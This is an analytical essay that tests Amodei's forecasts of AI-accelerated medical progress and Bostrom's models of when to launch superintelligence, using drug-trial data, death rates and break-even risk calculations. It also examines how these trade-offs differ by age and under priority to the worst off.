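The best-known case for rapid progress is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, such AI would make the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years. He thinks this could include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to 150.

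About one major new tool or idea, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, appears in biology each year. Amodei thinks these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew in the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If a shortage of talented researchers is what limits the rate of discovery, millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

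Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because intelligence can't remove every obstacle. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments can't begin until earlier ones have produced results. Good data are scarce, some living systems are too complex to predict, and laws and habits restrict what researchers can do. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies that biology doesn't yet have the data or tools to make full use of such capable AI. If so, AI might have to spend its first years building better instruments.

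Even if Amodei is right about the speed, a compressed century wouldn't achieve everything on his list. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A hundred years at that pace would cut them by 87%, and the 95% cut on his list would take almost 150 years.

The gap is much wider for lifespan. Amodei calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but much of that gain came from saving children, and rich countries can't repeat it. US life expectancy has more recently risen by about 0.1 years a year, so a century at that pace would add only ten of the seventy years needed. Adult death rates double with about every eight years of age, so raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would require cutting them more than 400-fold at every age, or slowing ageing itself. Amodei accepts that this would take new kinds of treatment and mentions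 drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. His figure of 150 therefore depends on a breakthrough against ageing, and faster progress of the usual kind wouldn't be enough.

Amodei's forecasts have become bolder since his 2024 essay. In it, he counted the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. He also expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that the damage from existing Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. In September 2026, while calling for slower AI development, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In November, he told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as Constantin reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026).

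Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the new timetable impossible. *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI division, has made predictions similar to Amodei's. Jeffrey Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, dismissed them as "complete BS". Vertex had asked about 50 AI firms to analyse 10,000 compounds, and none of them produced a viable drug on its own. This was a fair test of existing drug-discovery software, but not of AI that could run a whole research programme.

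### Why a new drug takes ten years

To develop a drug, researchers first choose a *target*, usually a protein they think helps cause a disease, and then look for a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in cells and animals before giving it to people. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether it is safe, Phase 2 trials test for signs that it works, and Phase 3 trials test it in a larger group for longer. If regulators approve the drug, the company still has to manufacture it and get it to patients.

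Choosing a target and refining a molecule typically takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug then spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and Europe, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Cancer drugs take longer, with *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* giving an average of 10.8 years for the three trial phases, and fewer than 5% of them get through all three. Leiden's *Here's how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%* (2026) puts the success rate across the whole industry at 10% to 20%.

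| Step | Usual time | Usual success rate | Results with AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 4 to 5 years | Unclear | About 18 months for one drug |
| Phase 1 | 7 to 8 years for all three phases and approval | 40% to 65% | 21 of 24 drugs |
| Phase 2 | As above | About 40% | 4 of 10 drugs |
| Phase 3 and approval | As above | About two thirds, if Leiden's range is right | First trial under way |

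Even if AI could design a perfect molecule in a day, the drug would not reach patients until about 2034 at the usual pace. This delay is the strongest objection to the idea that most diseases could be cured within a decade, because it leaves only two or three years to discover all the cures. *MIT Technology Review* makes the same point, saying that a drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Reports Pfizer Touts Gradual AI Integration* (2026). It adds that a drug company needs factories, regulatory experts and a sales force, several thousand people in all.

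Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a large trial can distinguish so small a benefit from chance. Doubling a drug's effect would cut the number of patients needed to about a quarter. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish. At that pace, researchers could learn from several failures within a decade, rather than the one they would have time for at seven years per attempt.

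COVID was an unusually easy case, though. So many people were catching it that the vaccine trials soon had enough infections to compare. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it has to last for years however well the drug works. A *surrogate endpoint*, such as a blood test that predicts who will become ill later, can shorten such a trial. Amodei hopes AI will help find these, and that computer predictions will replace some animal tests and some of the patients in control groups. Regulators would have to accept such methods first. Unless the system is reformed, he expects AI to "jam or overload" it with new drugs.

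### Rentosertib

AI has so far saved time in the early stages of drug development. One example is rentosertib, which the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company's AI analysed patients' tissue, identified a protein called TNIK as a new target and designed molecules to block it. This took about 18 months, roughly three years less than usual.

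Phase 1 began in 2021. In Phase 2a, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that, on average, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people.

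On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in what it calls the first Phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in 2029 or 2030 if things go well. That would be about ten years after the search for a target began. Human testing and approval would have taken eight or nine years, slightly longer than usual.

The trial also supports Amodei's view that much of this time is avoidable. About 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for only a year. Most of the remaining time will go to finding the patients, analysing the results and getting approval, and none of those steps depends on how quickly the lungs respond.

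The trial mainly measures how quickly patients lose lung capacity, according to a Chinese summary of the company's notice, 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Even if it succeeds, it wouldn't show directly that the drug prevents deaths.

### Whether AI's drugs succeed more often

Jayatunga and colleagues searched the drug pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* summarises their results. Of the 24 that had finished Phase 1, 21 (about 87%) succeeded. Only ten had finished Phase 2, and four of those succeeded, about the industry's usual rate.

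The likely reason is that the two phases test different things. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, success in Phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, and AI seems good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. Success in Phase 2 depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has not yet been shown to predict this better than people can.

Better molecules would still help a little. Of 100 ordinary drugs that enter trials, about 52 pass Phase 1 and 21 pass Phase 2. If 87 passed Phase 1 and the same 40% of those passed Phase 2, 35 would reach Phase 3, two thirds more than the 21 ordinary drugs.

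But even the Phase 1 advantage may not be real. Bender and colleagues point out that most of these companies work on well-understood targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results come from the companies themselves, and that some count a drug as "AI-discovered" when AI helped with only one step. The Phase 2 result is even weaker evidence, because with four successes out of ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

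*AI in Drug Discovery* describes two prominent failures. The company Recursion reported limited benefits from its drug REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut its workforce by 30% after its lead drug disappointed. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI may mainly speed up discovery, with little change in the chance that a drug succeeds.

But all of these drugs come from older AI. Those in the success-rate study had finished their trials by the end of 2023, so companies must have designed them well before today's models existed. If testing keeps taking seven years, nobody will know until the 2030s how often drugs designed by 2026 models succeed. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude has discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. If it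 does, it would be the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on, but one example can't show that AI will make such discoveries ten times as often.

Leiden's own company, Vertex, has a success rate in trials above 70%. If AI helped the whole industry match that by making better choices about which drugs to test, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce between 3.5 and 7 times as many treatments, even if trials got no faster. That success rate may be hard to copy, though, because Vertex is best known for treating cystic fibrosis, and researchers already understood its genetic cause but know far less about what causes Alzheimer's.

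### Whether life expectancy is close to its limit

Demographers have a different reason to doubt that death rates will fall quickly. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that life expectancy in countries where it was already high rose more slowly from 1990 to 2019 than before. The maximum lifespan did not change, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Olshansky and colleagues expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, according to the German sports-medicine magazine sportärztezeitung.

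Gains slow because someone saved from one disease of old age soon faces another. Preventing a cancer death in the United States adds about 12 years of life, according to figures from Philipson and colleagues. If about a fifth of people would otherwise die of cancer, ending it would raise life expectancy by only two or three years.

The main reply is that these trends come from a period when hardly anyone was treating ageing itself. *Progress Isn't Fast Enough*, from the longevity site Fight Aging!, argues that a biotech industry trying to slow or reverse ageing should do much better than one that treats its symptoms. There is some evidence from worms, whose lifespan can nearly double when a single gene is silenced, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, but nobody has shown anything close to that in people.

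Experts have also been wrong about how far death rates could fall. In the 1960s, after rich countries had nearly eliminated infectious diseases, many thought death rates could hardly fall further. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought large gains, as *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recounts. The same study finds that life expectancy is still rising in the healthiest parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland.

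Olshansky largely agrees with the critics about what much longer lifespans would require. His forecast applies only if nobody finds a way to slow ageing considerably, so it isn't evidence against AI finding one. But it counts against the idea that a lifespan of 150 would continue the trend of the last century.

### Deaths that need no new science

Some death rates could fall quickly without new drugs. If every country matched Japan's child death rate, deaths of children under five would fall from 4.67 million a year to about 300,000, assuming roughly 130 million births a year. That would prevent about 7% of all deaths and, if those children lived to about 80, nearly a fifth of all years of life lost each year.

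Existing medicine could prevent many adult deaths too. Cheap pills lower blood pressure, for example, but many people who need them don't take them. But preventing most deaths from dementia, and many from cancer, will require new science.

Amodei argues that medicines generally reach people once they exist, which is fair in comparison with nuclear power. But he accepts that wiping out infectious disease everywhere also depends on reducing poverty and inequality. AI could help reduce both without waiting for seven years of drug trials. That would require money, staff and working governments, which more intelligence alone won't provide.

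### Three paths for death rates

Suppose AI speeds up the ordinary 1.6% yearly fall in death rates for a decade or two, after which the fall returns to its usual pace. If the population's size and age stay constant, the lives lost to a year's delay are roughly

63 million × F × (1 − 1/k)

where F is the share by which death rates fall during the fast period and k is how many times faster than usual they fall. The last term allows for ordinary progress during the delay.

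| Path | Pace of progress | Fall in death rates | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.25 times the usual pace for 20 years | 33% | 4 million | 0.05 points |
| Middle | 3 times for 20 years | 62% | 26 million | 0.32 points |
| Fast | 10 times for 10 years | 80% | 45 million | 0.55 points |

The break-even figures count every death equally and leave out economic growth. If seven years of trials came before the fast period, the losses would be only about a tenth smaller, because people would still lose the same benefits, just later.

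The slow path fits AI's record in drug development so far. AI has made discovery faster and the molecules may be better, but trials take as long as ever and Phase 2 success rates haven't improved. Ordinary progress alone would cut death rates by 28% in 20 years, so delaying AI by a year would do little harm.

On the middle path, AI also gets better at choosing drug targets, so more drugs work and more diseases become treatable, but trials stay fairly slow. Vertex's record suggests that much higher success rates are possible, at least for some diseases. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, hopes to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, and says AI is already helping, though gradually.

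The fast path is the upper end of Amodei's forecast, a hundred years of progress in ten. It requires drugs that work far better than most do today, trials that take about a year, and health systems that can deliver the new treatments worldwide. The COVID vaccines show that a single product can get through trials that quickly, but regulators have never handled hundreds of new treatments at that speed.

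For AI that can do most intellectual work better than experts, the middle path seems the most reasonable guess. Such systems should improve the choice of drug targets, where today's AI has not yet shown an advantage, but they would still need trial patients, regulatory approval and time. The worked example is slightly more optimistic, since it assumes that AI halves death rates. On that assumption, a year's delay would lead to about 31.5 million more deaths worldwide, or 0.38 points. None of the three paths includes a treatment that slows ageing. If AI found one that eventually prevented almost every death, a year's delay could lead to close to 63 million more deaths.

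## Lives of centuries and the price of waiting

None of the three paths in the previous section includes a treatment that slows ageing. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which circulated in February 2026, assumes that AI will stop ageing, so that people live for centuries. Each death during a delay then means far more lost years of life. But very long lives raise the break-even risk reduction much less than they raise the number of years lost to delay, and one of the paper's inputs overstates the deaths from short delays by a factor of more than three.

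### Now or never

Bostrom's 97% cutoff for launching AI now rather than never depends on two estimates of how long people have left to live. Without AI, he estimates 40 years, which is life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30), rounded. With AI, he estimates an average of about 1,400 years, assuming that the yearly death rate stays at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

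A launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, hence the 97%. Bostrom also allows for life after AI being better as well as longer. If q0 and q1 are the quality of a year before and after AI, the risk cutoff is

1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

| Life expectancy after AI | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
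| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

By this standard, even 20 extra years of life would justify a one-in-three risk of extinction. Bostrom adds that some people might survive the launch of an AI with the wrong goals, so the tolerable chance of launching one could be higher. But the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as an AI keeping people alive in misery, and including them would lower the tolerable risk.

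Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because AI could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. He mentions that people might even copy their minds onto computers and keep backups. The figure is conservative only if AI can stop ageing. But even a fairly small chance of success gives a high cutoff. If AI had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60, they would live 194 years on average and the cutoff would be 79%.

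### The best date to launch

The timing model adds safety research. The risk starts at p0, and each year's work removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains. If that share is g, the risk shrinks at a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g), so removing 10% a year gives an r of 0.105. Someone alive today can then expect this many years of life if the launch happens t years from now:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t))/m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−r × t))/m1

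The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, consider waiting slightly longer when the risk has fallen to p. Over a year, safety work would cut the risk by r × p, and people would enjoy one more ordinary year. But a share m0 of them would die and lose their chance of a long life. The gains and losses are equal when

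p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls that far. The time this takes is Bostrom's formula for the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best date is today.

Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. With that wait, a person alive today can expect to live about 910 years, compared with 700 if the launch happens now. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to 2%, but life expectancy would be only 668 years, because more than half of the people alive today would have died before the launch.

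The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
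| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but that is a slip, since his formula gives 31.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, another year of waiting makes AI hardly any safer, while people keep dying at the usual rate. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further waiting gains little. The longest waits come at rates in between. For example, if the risk starts at 80%, the longest wait is about 20 years, which occurs when safety work removes around 2.5% of the risk each year.

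Even a short wait can matter a lot. If the risk starts at 80% and safety work removes 99% of it a year, the best wait is 1.1 years, which raises life expectancy from 280 years to about 1,360. The best wait is also short if safety work makes no progress, but in that case it's because waiting achieves nothing.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds three assumptions, which don't all change the result in the same direction. The example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year shows how much each one matters.

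A 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth 18, so a launch offers much less to gain. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable chance that AI kills everyone falls from 97% to 44%. Someone who discounts the future at 3% and thinks that chance is 50% should therefore refuse to launch if safety work can't reduce the risk.

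When safety progress is slow, discounting leads to waits that make little sense for people alive today. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years. In the model, about 3% of today's population is still alive by then, but in reality none would be.

Better lives favour an earlier launch. If life after AI is twice as good as life now, the best wait in the example falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. If it is ten times as good, the wait is 4.1 years, and even an infinitely good life would reduce it only to 3.6. This effect levels off because once the future is good enough, an ordinary year counts for almost nothing beside it, and people care only about reaching that future. A year of waiting costs them a share of it equal to the death rate plus the discount rate, written ρ. That share is 5.5%, however good the future is. The risk at which they should launch immediately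 therefore never rises above

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r)

which is 34% in the example.

Discounting can also bring the launch forward if AI makes life better. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%. Bostrom attributes this reversal to the size of the improvement, but in his formula it also depends on the speed of safety work. With life twice as good, discounting brings the launch forward only if safety work removes more than about 2.4% of the risk each year.

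The last assumption is that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom models this by applying the kind of curve economists use for consumption to years of life, with γ set at 0.26. Total value is proportional to the number of quality-adjusted, discounted years raised to the power 1 − γ, or 0.74. Studies in health economics typically put this power between 0.65 and 0.85.

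On this curve, doubling someone's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as valuable, so they would need at least a 60% chance of winning to accept the bet. A life of 1,400 years is worth 14 times as much as one of 40 years, not 35. That alone would lower the now-or-never cutoff only from 97% to 93%. In the example, which already includes discounting and better lives, using this curve lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The wait is 7.7 years if γ is 0.15 and 9.0 if it is 0.35.

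The curve fits extreme cases badly. It makes the first few days of a person's remaining life enormously valuable, which is why some of the best waits in Bostrom's table are only three or four days long. The larger uncertainty is how much the later centuries of a very long life are worth, since nobody has lived that long.

### A pause once the AI exists

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers build a system that can replace human experts, because researchers could then test that system directly and use it in their work. He therefore separates the time until such a system exists from any pause between building it and using it widely.

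In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25% a year for the next year. About half of the risk is gone after those 1.3 years. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. The calculations account for the 3% discount rate, better lives and the diminishing value of extra years.

The table shows the best pause if the AI is ready today and each of the five slower years removes 5% of the risk. The last two columns use different death rates during the pause.

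| Risk when the AI is ready | Usual death rate | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Death rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 2.6 years |

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows down at these points. The lengths therefore mostly reflect his assumptions, and nobody knows how long the rapid progress would last. The general advice to pause while safety is improving quickly is more reliable than any of the specific lengths.

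Bostrom also works out when it would be best to build the AI. In one example, the risk starts at 50%, building the AI would normally take ten years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until it is built. The best plan is then to build the AI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, at a risk of 26%. If developers used the ten years and then paused for just as long, the risk would be 16%. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it is the part of the paper that best fits Häggström's description of the paper as a case for accelerating AI.

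A pause guided by safety tests could be more useful than one with a fixed end date. In another of the models, the starting risk is unknown and could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and an AI with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails the test 20% of the time. The launch comes early if the AI keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people can stop waiting once the AI looks safe enough. The tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

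Bostrom warns that a real pause could go wrong in ways these models leave out. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast afterward. He thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He doubts it could last long, since any lead is only a few months.

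### If people live longer without AI

Waiting for AI is less dangerous if other medicine already keeps people alive. Suppose that within five years, ordinary research cuts deaths from ageing by 90%. Bostrom calculates that a 50-year wait for AI would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does today. The first five years would be as dangerous as they are now, and the other 45 would add only as much risk as four and a half years at today's rate.

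If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 without AI, longer life would stop being a reason to launch it. In the simplest timing model, it would be best to wait for as long as any risk remained. The pauses in the table are finite because its version of the model also assumes that AI makes life twice as good and that people discount the future. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% lengthens the best pause at a risk of 50% from 6.3 years to 14.9.

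Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly just before advanced AI arrives, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach most of the world. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise, for instance if less advanced AI helps someone make a biological weapon or contributes to a war. Higher death rates would be a reason for a shorter pause. But if existing AI produced a treatment for ageing, the case for hurrying to build more dangerous AI would be much weaker.

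### What a year's delay costs each person

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, a one-year delay shortens people's lives by an average of 34 years. During that year, 2.5% of people die, and each of them loses 1,400 years. That is an average loss of 35 years per person, offset by the one ordinary year that people live while they wait. This loss is almost as large as the 40 years that an average person has left without AI.

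With a 3% discount rate, the same delay loses only 0.8 years, because most of those 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. If AI raises life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400, the loss is 0.5 years without discounting and 0.2 years with it. Reasonable assumptions can therefore change the loss nearly 200-fold, but they change the break-even risk reduction only threefold.

| Life after AI | Discount rate | Cost of a year's delay | Value of a successful launch | Break-even risk reduction |
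|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 0% | 34 life-years | 1,400 life-years | 2.4 points |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 0.8 | 33 | 2.4 points |
| 60 years | 0% | 0.5 | 60 | 0.8 points |
| 60 years | 3% | 0.2 | 21 | 0.8 points |
| 1,000,000 years | 0% | 25,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 points |

The value of the future cancels out here, as it did in the general formula for the cost of delay. With discounting, a successful launch is worth 1/(m1 + ρ) life-years, and when the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay costs (m0 − m1)/(m1 + ρ). Dividing the cost by the value leaves

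Break-even risk reduction = m0 − m1

The discount rate no longer appears. A longer life increases both what people lose by dying during the delay and what they lose if AI kills them, and the two effects almost cancel. The break-even figure cannot exceed m0, today's death rate, even if AI makes people immortal.

Someone who expects people to live for a million years and someone who expects them to live for 1,400 years therefore need almost the same cut in risk to accept a year's delay. They would disagree much more about whether to launch now or never. If safety work cannot reduce the risk, the person who expects million-year lives would accept a launch with a 99.99% chance of killing everyone.

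The discount rate matters again when the risk is large. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the break-even reduction is 1.9 percentage points without discounting and 1.3 points at a 3% discount rate. The rate also matters when lifespans are uncertain. If AI has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60, a year's delay must cut the risk by 2.0 points to break even without discounting, but by only 1.1 points at 3%. Most of the average lifespan comes from the small chance of a very long life, and discounting removes most of that contribution.

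### Too many deaths in the first year

The break-even figure depends heavily on today's death rate, so that rate needs to be right. A constant annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives people 40 more years on average, but among 8.3 billion people it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real figure of 63 million.

The error comes from ignoring age. The model gives a child and a 90-year-old the same 2.5% chance of dying this year. In reality, most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so their death rate starts low and rises as they grow older. The model has the right average lifespan but puts far too many of the deaths in the early years, which matter most to the case against a short delay.

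The real world death rate is about 0.77% a year. If AI reduced it to 0.07%, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by

0.77 − 0.07 = 0.70 percentage points

instead of 2.4. The cost of the delay falls from 34 life-years to about 10 without discounting, and from 0.8 to about 0.2 at a 3% discount rate. Counting every death equally is the right method here, because an old person who lived to see the launch would gain the same 1,400 years as a young one.

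The case in which AI adds only 20 years is harder to correct. A constant death rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7% a year, is more than twice today's real rate, so putting the real rate into the formula would imply that AI increases deaths. A proper estimate would need separate death rates for each age.

Better lives raise the corrected figure considerably. If life after AI is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, a year's delay must cut the risk by 2.2 percentage points to break even, compared with 4.0 in Bostrom's version. Longer lives account for only 0.7 of those 2.2 points. But in the earlier example, where a year of life is worth 6 and can never be worth more than 7, no amount of wealth could make life twice as good. With that ceiling, better lives could raise the break-even figure from 0.7 to at most 1.1 points.

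### Why the correction matters less for long delays

People now alive will age during a long delay, and their death rate will rise towards the one in the model. The United Nations expects deaths to nearly double by 2100. Assuming a steady rise, a rough calculation gives these shares of people now alive who would die before the launch.

| Length of delay | Bostrom's model | Closer to reality |
|---|---|---|
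| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 22% | 8% |
| 40 years | 63% | Nearly 40% |
| 100 years | 92% | Almost everyone |

The model overstates deaths more than threefold for a one-year delay, but by only about 60% for a 40-year delay. For a delay of a century it understates them, because its constant death rate leaves 8% of people alive when almost all would be dead. After 40 years, nearly 2% of the people still alive would be dying each year, so for them another year of delay would have to cut the risk by nearly 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, not far below Bostrom's 2.4.

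Most of the waits his models favour are short enough for the error to matter. The next table gives the best wait for the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, recalculated with the more realistic death rates.

| Assumptions | Best wait in the model | Risk at launch | Best wait, realistic deaths | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lives only | 9.4 years | 19% | About 17 years | 8% |
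| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | About 19 years | 7% |
| With life also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | About 11 years | 16% |
| With γ also at 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% | About 12 years | 14% |

The same correction lengthens the best pause after developers have built the AI. If the AI is ready today and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to about six, which is longer than the brief pause the paper describes. The correction also weakens the argument for building AI quickly. In the example where AI would normally take ten years to build, the best launch date moves from just over one year away to about six. That is still earlier than the normal date, so a case for acceleration remains under Bostrom's assumptions about safety progress.

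## Whose lives count: the old, the young and people not yet born

The world's average death rate combines very different individual risks. An 80-year-old is about thirty times as likely as a 40-year-old to die in the next year, and so has far more to lose by waiting for AI. People who don't yet exist can't die during a delay, but they will never live if a catastrophe ends humanity first. The break-even risk reduction for a delay can therefore vary by a factor of many millions, depending on whose interests count.

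### Why the old are in more of a hurry

Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. His models give everyone the same death rate, but they are easy to rerun by age. Suppose the yearly chance of dying is 0.07% at 20 and 0.2% at 40, and doubles every eight years after that. Suppose also, as in the previous section, that AI would stop ageing and give people 1,400 years of life on average. If the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay benefits a person only if it cuts that risk by more than their chance of dying this year minus 0.07 percentage points.

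The last two columns of the table show how long each person should want to wait if the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year.

| Age now | Chance of dying this year | Cut in risk that one year of delay must buy | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | Almost none | 27 years | 3% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 0.13 points | 18 years | 8% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 1.5 points | 8 years | 22% |
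| 80 | 6.4% | 6.3 points | 2 years | 41% |

The world's average death rate of 0.77% is roughly that of a 55-year-old, but half the world's people are younger than about 31. If everyone voted purely to maximise their own life expectancy, a majority would therefore accept a year's delay in return for cutting the risk by a few hundredths of a percentage point, far less than the 0.70 points needed at the average death rate. The figure based on the average is much higher because a minority of old people would lose so much by waiting.

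Serious illness has the same effect as age. A 30-year-old with a 20% chance of dying this year would want a year's delay only if it cut the risk of a failed launch by about 20 percentage points. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

These differences shrink when people care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel. He is more concerned about who makes the decision. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch might never happen. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could keep postponing the launch.

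### Priority to the worst off

On a *prioritarian* view, a benefit counts for more if the person who receives it is badly off. A prioritarian would give $100 to a poor woman rather than a rich one even if it helped them both equally, so the view doesn't depend on the fact that money matters less to the rich.

Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and can't wait for the risk to fall. For a group of nine 40-year-olds and one 80-year-old whose interests all count equally, a year's delay must cut the risk by about 0.75 points to be worthwhile, which is close to the figure for the whole world. If the 80-year-old's interests count double, the required cut rises to about 1.3 points.

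He also thinks global poverty strengthens the argument. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it. For a short delay, however, the relevant figure is the chance of dying during it. Africa's younger population has a lower yearly death rate than Europe's, so a smaller share of Africans would die during a year's wait. The poor may still have more to gain from growth, but their shorter lives are a weak reason to avoid a delay of a year or two.

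It is also unclear who counts as badly off when the benefit is life itself. Someone with few years left seems badly off, which would give the old priority. But a 90-year-old has already lived longer than most people do, which might give priority to the young.

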